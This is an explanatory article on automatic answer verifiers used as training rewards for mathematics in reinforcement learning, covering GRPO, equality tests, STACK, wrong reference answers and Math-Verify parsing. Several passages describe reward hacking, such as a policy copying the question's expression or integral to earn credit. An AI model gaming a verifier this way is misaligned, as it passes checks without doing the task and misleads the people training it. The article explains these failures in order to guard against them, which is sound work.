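# Automatic answer verification as a training reward for mathematics: methods, limits and errors

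## What an answer verifier does in reinforcement learning

An answer verifier is a program that compares the final answer in a language model's response with a stored correct answer and returns a score, usually 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Developers use verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward comes from such a check rather than from human ratings or a model that predicts those ratings. Mathematics suits the method because many problems have a short final answer that is already recorded.

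The stored answer is called the reference answer. The model being trained is the policy, and each response it produces to a problem during training is a rollout. A rule-based verifier is fixed code that uses patterns to find the answer in the response, tidies it up, and compares it with the reference answer numerically or algebraically. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the response and the reference answer and gives a verdict. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier as a function that takes the response, the reference answer and, optionally, the problem, and returns 1 when the response is equivalent to the reference answer, given the problem. Because the problem is optional, a verifier may have to compare the two answers without seeing the question.

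### One training step

Suppose the training set contains this problem: "Someone shuffles the letters A, B, C and D. What is the probability that A ends up before B?" The reference answer is 1/2. The policy samples eight rollouts, which differ because sampling is random. Each contains some reasoning and ends with a final answer, which the policy is usually instructed to put in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the code can find it. The verifier compares each final answer with 1/2. If it accepts two and rejects six, two rollouts receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0.

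The training algorithm next converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than its group. A common choice of algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

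where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. With two acceptances among eight, the mean is 0.25. When $k$ of the $G$ rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here gives $\sqrt{12}/8$, or about 0.433. Each accepted rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

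The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage, so the verdict on the final answer also determines whether all the reasoning before it becomes more or less probable. To restrain these changes, GRPO limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a rollout's probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

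Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how much one problem contributes to the update, leaving the two brakes aside. For rewards of 0 and 1 the contribution is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction to move the model's parameters to make the accepted rollouts more likely, $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the rejected rollouts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, $\sigma$ is 0.433, as computed above. It peaks at 0.5 when half the rollouts pass and falls to zero when all eight get the same reward.

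The policy thus learns nothing about a problem from a group with equal rewards. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the GRPO formula is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, there is no contrast between success and failure to learn from. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a unanimous group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% for $p$ = 0.5 but 66% for $p$ = 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the average chance at 44% over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling problems and discards those on which all the rollouts passed or all failed, until the batch is full. The rewards in a group vary only if the verifier's verdicts do, so if just one rollout in eight is correct and the verifier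 rejects it, the group counts as eight failures and is discarded.

### Where the method came from

Answer checks were used as rewards before the practice had its current name. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scored its rollouts with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good a response is. GRPO was attractive because it used less memory than the older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

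*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and replaced the reward model with a verification function. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the function compared the last number in the response with the stored answer. The models were trained with PPO and received a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on the GSM8K test and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 percentage points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%.

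Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a far larger effect. Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on human-written solutions in between. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That required more than five million rewards across mathematics, coding and logic, too many for human graders to assign. The rewards came from rules instead. For mathematics, the main rule checked the boxed answer, and a minor one checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, credit *DeepSeek-R1* with making RLVR popular.

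*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for using rules instead of neural reward models. Neural reward models had proved open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the whole process. *Tulu 3* tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward and got noisier results than with the verifiable reward alone. That comparison covered only GSM8K, so it is weak evidence for a general claim. A less disputable advantage of rules is that a few lines of code can check an answer with almost no computation and no human labeling.

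This arrangement depends on the code being right. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not it is correct. This follows from the formula, in which the reference answer affects training only through the rewards.

### Three senses of equality

A correct answer of 1/2 can be written in several ways. Suppose a problem asks for the probability that A comes before B in a random order of four letters. A comes before B in 12 of the 24 orders, so a rollout that counts them may well end with 12/24, while another may end with 0.5. These answers are equal as numbers but differ as text, so a verifier needs a definition of "equal", and there are at least three to choose from.

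Text equality means that the two answers have the same characters in the same order. It is the easiest kind of equality to program, but if the reference answer is 1/2, it rejects both 0.5 and 12/24. It also rejects "1 / 2" unless the code removes the spaces first.

A structural equality check compares expressions after software has parsed them. A computer algebra system, which is software for exact mathematics, stores an expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or symbols at the tips. Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* shows how SymPy, a free system written in Python, stores *xy* + 3 as the sum of the product of *x* and *y* and the whole number 3. Two expressions are structurally equal if their trees are the same, so spacing doesn't matter but the form of the expression does. SymPy's tutorial page *Gotchas* warns that the == sign tests structure and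 therefore returns "False" for $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$, because one tree is a power and the other is a sum of three terms.

Two answers are equal in mathematical value if they denote the same number or, for formulas, if they agree wherever both have a value. This is usually what a mathematics teacher means by equal answers. SymPy's tutorial suggests subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying to see whether the result is 0. According to the tutorial, this works well for most common expressions, but no method can determine equality for all symbolic expressions.

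The structural test can give surprising results even for plain numbers. SymPy reduces a fraction of whole numbers to lowest terms on creation, so 12/24 and 1/2 become the same object. The decimal 0.5 is a floating-point number, a different kind of object with limited precision. Until 2024, SymPy still treated 1/2 and 0.5 as equal when they stood alone, though it already distinguished $x^2$ from $x^{2.0}$. In June 2024, Aaron Meurer (2024), one of its developers, announced that the == test would return "False" for 1/2 and 0.5 as well, because the two kinds of number have different properties. SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.13* list this as a breaking change, meaning that it can change how existing programs behave. A verifier that relied on == alone would have accepted 0.5 for 1/2 before the upgrade and rejected it afterwards, with no change to its own code.

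The choice of definition directly affects the advantages. Suppose two of the eight rollouts end in 1/2, one in 0.5, one in 12/24, and four in wrong answers. The table gives each rollout's advantage under each kind of comparison. The structural comparison uses SymPy 1.13. A positive advantage means the verifier accepted the answer.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Same text | Same structure | Same value |
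|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 12/24 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Under text comparison, the rollout that correctly counted the 24 orders gets the same downward push as one that guessed 1/24. The two rollouts that happened to write 1/2 get a larger upward push than they would if the verifier had recognised all four correct answers. The policy therefore learns from this group, in part, to write fractions in the form the verifier accepts.

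Checking for equal value also misses some answers a person would accept. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which are the same duration, and 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle if the problem is about geometry. To match such answers, the verifier has to take into account the units or the question.

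### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, such as 12/24 under text comparison. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Whether an answer counts as correct depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive. In most work on mathematical verifiers, both terms refer only to the correctness of the final answer, and they do here too.

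The following counts are invented. A verifier has judged 1,000 responses, and a careful person has then gone through them all again.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Total | 346 | 654 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects (60 of 400, or 15%). The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (6 of 600, or 1%). Recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts (340 of 400, or 85%), so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (340 of 346, or 98.3%).

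Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrong acceptances, but they have different denominators, and precision depends on how often the policy answers correctly. Suppose the same verifier, with the same two error rates, checks 1,000 responses to much harder problems, of which only 20 are correct. It accepts 17 of the correct responses and 1% of the 980 wrong ones, which is about 10. Precision falls to about 63%, so more than a third of the rewards go to wrong answers. Precision measured on easy problems can therefore be a poor guide to precision on hard ones.

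The share of rejected answers that are correct also differs from the false negative rate. In the table, 60 of the 654 rejected answers are correct, or 9%, while the false negative rate is 15%. Published studies use both measures. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers, which means a false negative rate of 14%, whereas the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues report is a share of rejected answers. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how many correct answers the verifier accepted.

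## Setting the rules for which answers count as correct

A verifier's error rates are meaningful only after someone has decided which answers count as correct. That decision depends on the question as well as the answer, because two equal expressions can both be correct for one question when only one of them is correct for another. Teachers who set computer-marked homework faced this problem long before anyone trained language models on mathematics, and their software provides detailed examples of how to handle it.

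One such system is STACK, which marks mathematics exercises using the computer algebra system Maxima. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* describes a student who has to expand $(x+1)^2$ and writes $x^2+x+x+1$. The answer has the right value and no brackets, but the student has not simplified $x+x$ to $2x$. STACK therefore offers seven tests of differing strictness, and each question's author picks which to use. The strictest requires structural equality. A slightly looser one ignores the order of sums and products, so that $x+y$ matches $y+x$ but $x+x$ does not match $2x$. Algebraic equivalence, the most common choice, tests for equal value by subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the result.

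### Equal expressions that do not answer the question

Suppose the task is to factor $x^2-1$ and the reference answer is $(x-1)(x+1)$. A verifier that tests only for equal value will accept $x^2-1$, so a policy could earn the reward by copying the expression from the question. The same verifier accepts "17 × 23" as the answer to "Compute 17 × 23".

Requiring a product does not solve the problem, as Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2010), in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, point out, because $1 \times (x^2-1)$ is a product too. They also show that "factor" has at least five possible meanings, using the polynomial $x^8+16x^4+48$:

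- Any split into smaller polynomials will do, such as $(x^4+4)(x^4+12)$.
- The factors must not split further over the integers, which gives $(x^2-2x+2)(x^2+2x+2)(x^4+12)$.
- The factors must not split further over the real numbers, so $x^4+12$ becomes two quadratics with irrational coefficients.
- The coefficients may include the imaginary unit $i$ but no irrational numbers. The two quadratics then split into four linear factors, and $x^4+12$ stays whole.
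- The coefficients may be any complex numbers, which leaves eight linear factors.

STACK's factoring test works over the integers, or equivalently the rational numbers. According to STACK's *Algebraic Form*, the test checks separately that the response equals the reference and that it is a product of powers of distinct factors that cannot be factored further. The factors can be in any order. STACK has similar two-part tests for partial fractions and completing the square.

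Bradford and colleagues offer a general way to draw these lines by classifying the steps needed to rewrite the response as the reference answer. Some steps are free, such as swapping the terms of a sum. Venial steps, such as replacing 6 − 6 by 0, are ones the student should have taken but that the exercise isn't about. Fatal steps are the work the question was meant to test. A step's class can depend on the subject, so multiplying two matrices is fatal in a lesson on matrix multiplication but may be venial in a later one. A teacher can deduct a mark for a venial omission, but a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't, so its designer must decide whether each such omission passes or fails.

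### Questions with many correct answers

An antiderivative of a function $f$ is a function whose derivative is $f$. Adding a constant to an antiderivative gives another one, because the derivative doesn't change. For instance, $\tfrac12\log|x+3|$ and $\tfrac12\log|2x+6|$ differ only by the constant $\tfrac12\log 2$. A plain equality test rejects one when the other is the reference. STACK's *Calculus answer tests* include one that allows for the constant, with an option to accept answers that omit it.

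Even a rule that accepts any answer differing from the reference by a constant can be too narrow. The usual answer for the antiderivative of $1/x$ is $\log|x|+C$, but Shulman (2025), in *log|x| + C revisited*, objects that this is wrong if $C$ is a single constant. Because $1/x$ is undefined at zero, its graph has two separate pieces, and the antiderivative can have a different constant on each. A response that gave two constants would be more complete than the reference answer, but a test for a constant difference would reject it.

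Differential equations have families of solutions, and the names of the parameters are arbitrary. STACK can look for a renaming that turns $A\sin x + B\cos x$ into $a\sin x + b\cos x$. It tries every possible assignment of names, and because the number of assignments grows as the factorial of the number of variables, STACK limits the test to four variables. The question's author can also exclude $x$ from the renaming so that it keeps its meaning. Renaming cannot match these expressions to $R\sin(x+\varphi)$, which describes the same family in a different form.

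When an answer has several parts, the rules must specify whether order matters and whether every part is required. The solutions of $x^2=4$ form a set, so "2, −2" and "−2, 2" are the same answer, whereas the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,100 university problems, counts a problem as solved only if the response identifies every requested item, such as all the saddle points of a surface. Repeated roots also need a rule. According to *AlgEquiv*, its published record of test verdicts, STACK does not match $(x-2)^2=0$ with $x=2$, because the root occurs twice in the first equation and once in the second. That is too strict if the question only asks which numbers solve the equation.

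### Notation, units and rounding

The same record shows STACK rejecting "1" when the reference is "x = 1", on the ground that the answer should be an equation. This is right for a question about the equation of a vertical line, but it would be a false negative for "Solve x + 2 = 3". STACK also accepts 0.5 for 1/2 but rejects 0.33 for 1/3, which is right if the question requires an exact value and wrong if it requires two decimal places. For such cases, STACK's *Answer test results* lists separate tests for significant figures, decimal places, relative and absolute tolerance, and strict or lenient treatment of units.

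The table gives one reasonable set of rules for some short questions. The last column holds answers that a careless verifier might accept.

| Question | Reference | Also correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor $x^2-1$ | $(x-1)(x+1)$ | $(x+1)(x-1)$ | $x^2-1$ |
| Solve $x+2=3$ | 1 | $x=1$ | |
| Give the equation of the vertical line through (1, 5) | $x=1$ | $x-1=0$ | 1 |
| Solve $x^2=4$ | 2, −2 | $x=\pm 2$ | 2 |
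| Where do the two lines meet? | (1, 2) | $x=1$, $y=2$ | (2, 1) |
| What percentage of 80 is 20? | 25 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Write 1/3 to two decimal places | 0.33 | .33 | 1/3 |
| How long is the trip, in minutes? | 180 | 180 minutes | 3 |

Several of these rows are debatable. For example, "3 hours" is a correct duration for the trip, but it ignores the instruction to use minutes. The designer needs to settle each case before writing code and, where possible, state in the question what form the answer should take.

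Some reference answers depend on conditions that the question doesn't state. One *U-MATH* problem is to find when a particle with position $s(t)=2t^3-3t^2-12t+8$ is speeding up. The formula alone gives the intervals (−1, ½) and (2, ∞), but the reference answer starts the first interval at 0, on the unstated assumption that time isn't negative.

### Comparing with a reference or testing a property

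A verifier can test the property that makes an answer correct instead of comparing the response with a stored answer. For example, it can substitute a proposed root into the equation or differentiate a proposed antiderivative. For questions with many unrelated correct answers, this is the only workable method. If the task is to name an irrational number between 1 and 2 and the reference is $\sqrt2$, any equality test will reject $\sqrt3$, which is also correct.

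Substituting a proposed root into the equation can show that it is correct, but not that the response has found every root. For $x^2-5x+6=0$ the answer "2" passes, although 3 is also a solution. To catch the omission, the verifier needs the number of roots or a complete reference set.

Bradford and colleagues work out what completeness requires for systems of linear equations. Take the single equation $x+y+z=3$. A response might describe its solutions as

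$$(1,1,1)+s\,(1,-1,0)+t\,(0,1,-1)$$

where $s$ and $t$ can be any numbers. The verifier substitutes the starting point and then the starting point plus each direction in turn, which gives (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). All three satisfy the equation, and because the equation is linear, this proves that every combination does. Now replace the last direction by (2, −2, 0). The three substitutions still succeed, but the two directions are parallel, so the response describes a line and misses most of the plane of solutions. A further check has to confirm that the number of independent directions is right, here two.

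Checking an antiderivative by differentiating it misses some errors. It cannot detect a missing constant of integration, so STACK has a separate test for that. It also accepts an integral that the policy has copied from the question, because the derivative of $\int f(x)\,dx$ is $f(x)$. Ximera, a platform for interactive textbooks at Ohio State University, has a validator that compares derivatives, which according to its documentation can cause problems outside indefinite integrals. For a definite integral, any number would pass, because the correct answer is a number and every number has derivative zero.

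A property test can be exact and still reward the wrong skill. For the exercise "reduce the matrix $M$ to upper triangular form", Bradford and colleagues propose checking that all entries below the diagonal are zero and, if $M$ is invertible, that the response has the same determinant as $M$ up to sign. These checks are correct if the student may swap rows and add multiples of one row to another. But for every invertible 3 × 3 matrix, they accept the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and $\det M$, so a policy could earn the reward by computing one determinant, without practising row reduction.

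Property tests are hard to apply in practice because they need the question in a form that a program can use, and training sets usually store it as prose. STACK's integration test has the same problem because it receives only the student's answer and the model answer. It usually recovers the function to be integrated by differentiating the model answer. When that fails, the question's author has to supply the function.

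### Training only on easily checked answers

Developers can avoid most of these cases by choosing questions whose answers are easy to compare. *DAPO* collected problems from the web and competition sites, with answers that included numbers, formulas and other expressions. Because parsing rules for all of these were hard to write, it selected or rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, as in the AIME. A language model did the rewriting in four steps: identify the form of the answer, change the question so that it asks for an integer computed from the parts of that form, solve the new question, and state the integer. The resulting set has 17,000 problems, whose answers a verifier can check by comparing integers.

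In their worked example, the original problem is to find the smallest possible $x$ if $x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113=0$. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer, $k-m\sqrt n$ with integers $k$, $m$ and $n$, and the task is to find $k+m+n$. The new reference answer is 19.

This example shows both kinds of error. *DAPO* gives the original answer as $11-2\sqrt6$, but completing the square turns the equation into $(x-11)^2+(y-8)^2=72$, a circle with radius $6\sqrt2$, so the smallest $x$ is $11-6\sqrt2$. The integers in both expressions add up to 19, so a rollout that arrived at $11-2\sqrt6$ would still earn the reward. The verifier can also reject correct answers, because the rewritten question does not require $n$ to be free of square factors. Since $6\sqrt2$ equals $3\sqrt8$, $2\sqrt{18}$ and $\sqrt{72}$, the sums 22, 31 and 84 also fit the wording, but the verifier rejects them. AIME questions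 usually prevent this with an extra condition, such as requiring a fraction to be in lowest terms. The developers describe the rewritten problems as satisfactory "in most cases" and give no error rate.

*DAPO* reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model that scored near zero. Training on integer answers was evidently enough to reach that score. But the AIME has only integer answers, so the score does not measure whether the policy lost anything on other kinds of question.

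Xu and colleagues looked for such a loss. They trained one model on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a dataset with mostly simple answers, and another on 5,000 Big-Math questions on which a rule-based verifier was known to produce false negatives. Both runs used that verifier. In a third run, a small language model re-examined the answers that the rules had rejected. They tested the models on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, and used a language model to mark the responses. The table gives the accuracy of two base models after training.

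| Training questions and verifier | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, rules only | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Hard to check, rules only | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Hard to check, rules plus small model | 68.7% | 69.1% |

The top two rows isolate the effect of the training questions, and both models did worse with the easily checked set. The evidence is modest, because the gap for Qwen2.5-7B is about 14 questions and half of the test questions came from Big-Math, the source of the harder training set. On MATH and on a set of olympiad problems, the two training sets finished within two percentage points of each other. Training only on easily checked answers thus seems to hurt performance little on ordinary problems and more on problems with the kinds of answers it excludes. The larger gain in the bottom row suggests that hard-to-check questions help most when the verifier can grade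 them correctly.

### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

Even a perfect comparison can give a wrong verdict if the reference answer is incomplete or wrong. An incomplete reference, which lists only one of several valid answers, causes false negatives. A wrong reference also causes false negatives, and it rewards any rollout that makes the same mistake.

Zhu and Kang (2026) came across the problem while studying how wrong reference answers affect training in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They began with a dataset from earlier research that was supposed to contain only wrong answers, built by running Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems and keeping the answers that did not match the references. They read 20 of these at random and found that eight were correct.

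The researchers then checked every supposedly wrong answer in the set. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its reference answer and listed all the valid answers it could find. A rule-based verifier, Math-Verify, compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 rechecked those that still did not match. The researchers inspected samples of 100 verdicts by hand, revised the instructions when they found mistakes, and found none in the final sample. They removed 16.4% of the answers because these were judged correct after all. Incomplete references affected 9.0% of the original set, and failures to recognise equivalent answers accounted for the rest.

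The 16.4% could be too high or too low. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, which would inflate the figure, but this did no harm to Zhu and Kang's purpose because an unnecessary removal only made their dataset smaller. The procedure may well also have missed some correct answers, since if the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time. The 9.0% comes from a set that contained only answers that had failed to match, where incomplete references are especially common, so it does not mean that one in eleven DeepScaleR references is incomplete.

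Other audits found high error rates in related kinds of data. Gupta and Joshi cite faults in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which grade individual solution steps, and in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 tasks (62%) in a sample that paired English questions with database queries. None of these figures comes from a random sample of final answers in a mathematics training set, so they don't give a reliable error rate for such answers, but they do show that references written by people need checking. The only remedy for wrong references that Gupta and Joshi found in their survey was to verify the references again.

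### Choosing a rule

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for people who build verifiers, recommends starting with the simplest rule that accepts every valid answer. Multiple-choice letters need only an exact match, not a computer algebra system. If only the formatting can vary, the verifier can clean up the text before comparing it. Decimal results need a numerical tolerance, and formulas that can be written in several forms need a symbolic test. Each looser rule accepts more correct answers but can also accept more wrong ones.

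A dataset with mixed question types should not use one rule for every answer. STACK's documentation makes the same point about ways of simplifying sets, saying "There isn't one rule which will work here". A designer can store the answer type, such as integer, set, ordered pair, equation or factored polynomial, next to each reference answer and use it to choose the test. If a question has a few valid answers, the dataset can list them all.

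NVIDIA also advises removing only differences that don't matter for the task, and choosing tolerances to suit the units and expected precision. The guide's sample code allows a relative error of one in a million. This is sensible for a measured length, but for a count of 10,000,000, the code would also accept 10,000,005.

The most useful tests of a new rule are wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. For the factoring question, these should include $x^2-1$ and $1\times(x^2-1)$.

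## Extracting and parsing the final answer

Before a verifier can check a final answer, it has to find that answer in a response that may be thousands of words long. It then has to work out which number, set or formula the text stands for, because the rules for correct answers apply to mathematical objects.

Language models write most of their formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{1}{2}` stands for ½ and `\boxed{5}` draws a box around 5. *Math-Verify* is an open-source verifier that reads both LaTeX and plain expressions such as 1/2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets, introduced it in January 2025 to grade test answers, and developers also use it to compute training rewards.

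### From response to verdict

Suppose the policy answers the question about the shuffled letters like this, and the reference answer is `$\frac{1}{2}$`:

```
A comes first in \boxed{6} of the 24 orders. But A only has to
precede B, so \boxed{p = \left(\dfrac{12}{24}\right)}
```

Math-Verify searches the response with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and tries them in order of priority. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), which used the library to mark models' answers, lists the order. An explicit statement of the final answer comes first. Boxes and looser phrases with "final answer" share second priority, followed by "answer: 3" and then "answer is 3". The response above has two boxes and none of these phrases. Math-Verify tries the last match first when several have equal priority, which suits a response that corrects itself. It therefore takes the second box and ignores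 the 6.

If Math-Verify cannot parse a match, the program moves on to the next one. hynky1999 (2025), who wrote the original version of this procedure, says its purpose is to improve answer retrieval. But if the final answer is garbled, the verifier may judge an intermediate result instead.

Normalisation then removes the LaTeX box and the commands `\left` and `\right`, which only adjust the size of the brackets. It can also repair common slips, such as `frac13` for 1/3, and drop units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10. A verifier that drops units accepts answers with or without them, but it also treats 10 cm and 10 m as the same answer.

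The remaining text is `p = (\dfrac{12}{24})`. A parser converts this into a SymPy expression by following a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions out of smaller ones. One rule defines a fraction as a fraction command followed by two expressions in braces. The conversion package, *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0*, has one file for the grammar and another for the code that acts on each rule, and a mistake in either can produce the wrong object. For this answer, the parser produces an equation between the symbol *p* and the fraction 12/24. Since the equation only gives a value to a single symbol, Math-Verify keeps only the value.

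The last stage compares the result with the reference, using tests that depend on the type of object. Math-Verify first compares the text and structure of the two expressions. For numbers, it then checks whether they agree to a chosen precision and whether SymPy can simplify their difference to zero. It compares finite sets element by element and matrices entry by entry, and it allows for reversed inequalities, so $a<2$ matches $2>a$. In the example, SymPy evaluates 12/24 to 1/2, and the rollout receives the reward.

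### Why the order of the two answers matters

Swapping the reference and the response can change Math-Verify's result. The program accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality $1<x<2$, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval.

The developers made the verifier reject an inequality when the reference is an interval, to prevent reward hacking. A question that asks for the solution of an inequality already contains an inequality, which the policy could learn to copy as its answer. If the question is "Solve $x^2-3x+2<0$" and the reference is (1, 2), a verifier that converted inequalities to intervals might solve the copied inequality itself and reward the policy. The rule also rejects $1<x<2$, which is correct. Telling the policy to answer in interval notation should avoid most of these false negatives, and the `allow_set_relation_comp` setting can turn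 the rule off.

The other asymmetry concerns chains of equalities. When the reference is 101, Math-Verify accepts a response that ends with $a+2z=2z+a=101$, because the chain leads to the right number. It rejects a response of just 101 if the chain is the reference. An equation can be the last line of a calculation or the answer itself, and Math-Verify has no access to the question to determine which. It relies on the form of the reference, on the assumption that someone has already cleaned up the references.

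Code that calls the library therefore has to pass the reference first. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, from an open-source project for building AI agents, marks this step with the comment "Order matters!" It also returns an error instead of a rejection when either answer fails to parse. A training system can then leave that rollout out of the update, whereas a reward of 0 would push the policy away from an answer the verifier never judged.

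The asymmetry prevents only one way of getting credit by copying the question. The comparison stage evaluates expressions so that 1 + 1 + 1 matches 3, and hynky1999 noted that it also evaluates integrals. If the question asks for the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3, a response that repeats $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ gets full marks because SymPy evaluates it to 4. The developer considered several ways to prevent this and decided it was too much work.

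### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Math-Verify's first large application was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One of the leaderboard's tests used 1,324 problems from MATH's highest difficulty level. The prompt included five worked examples, and models had to copy their closing sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The leaderboard's program extracted the text in place of [ANSWER] and parsed it with SymPy. If a model introduced its answer in other words, the program counted the answer as wrong.

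*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 percentage points, or about 61 problems, when Hugging Face replaced this program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models in February 2025. Algebra scores rose the most, by 8.27 points, which Hugging Face attributes to the many algebra answers that are sets or matrices. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for the DeepSeek models nearly tripled, because those models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old program could not read.

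The table gives some of the old program's failures at each stage.

| Stage | Answer | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | Found nothing | 5 |
| Extraction | `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | Found nothing | 1/9 |
| Parsing | $2x+4y+z-19=0$ | 0 | The equation |
| Parsing | $(-\infty,-14)\cup(-3,\infty)$ | Found nothing | Union of two intervals |
| Parsing | 100% | Found nothing | 1 |
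| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Unequal | Equal |
| Comparison | $k=1$ and 1 | Unequal | Equal |
| Comparison | $\{1\}\cup\{1,4\}$ and $\{1,4\}$ | Unequal | Equal |

Other programs of the period had similar gaps. *Hendrycks Math extraction rule seems too strict* (fzyzcjy, 2024) describes one that took everything between the first and last dollar signs, which usually enclose a LaTeX formula. It could not extract the answer from `\[ \boxed{42} \]`, which is also valid LaTeX but has no dollar signs.

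A program that accepted every answer would produce the highest scores, so higher scores do not prove that a new verifier is better. In an earlier test on the outputs of 607 models, the average score was 8.1% with the old program, 12.7% with a verifier from the Qwen developers and 13.3% with the new one. hynky1999 also inspected results by hand and judged the new program the most accurate, but did not report how many wrong answers it accepted. Still, most of the failures in the table are plain errors, and accepting wrong answers could hardly explain why models that box their answers gained the most.

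### Parsers that return the wrong object

A developer can count the cases where a parser returns nothing. The error on the equation in the table is harder to detect because the old program returned a valid number, 0, apparently by keeping only what followed the equals sign.

Keeping only the right-hand side of an equation can make the verifier reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Suppose the correct answer is an equation with 0 on the right, so the parser reduces a correct response to 0. If the reference is stored as the full equation, the two do not match and the verifier rejects the response. If the same parser also reduces the reference to 0, the correct response passes, but so do $x+y+z=0$, every other equation with 0 on the right, and the bare number 0.

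Math-Verify had a bug of this type in its first weeks. xiaobanni (2025) reported in *Some wrong cases* that it accepted 1 when the reference was the mixed number $2\frac{1}{2}$. The parser had multiplied 2 by ½, as algebraic notation normally implies. It would therefore have rejected the correct answer 2.5. A response that wrote $2\frac{1}{2}$ would have passed, because the parser misread both sides in the same way, so the bug could easily go unnoticed. The developer soon fixed it.

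The same report shows that missing dollar signs can lead to many wrong verdicts. In xiaobanni's first run, the answers had no dollar signs, and nine of the 18 verdicts were wrong. The program matched a reference that included $\sqrt{19}$ to the answer 1, probably because it had extracted only the leading digit. A second run, with dollar signs and a few other corrections, fixed seven of the nine errors. Math-Verify requires such delimiters around most LaTeX because, according to its developer, rules have great difficulty finding an answer in text without them. Dataset references often lack these delimiters, so the designer has to add them.

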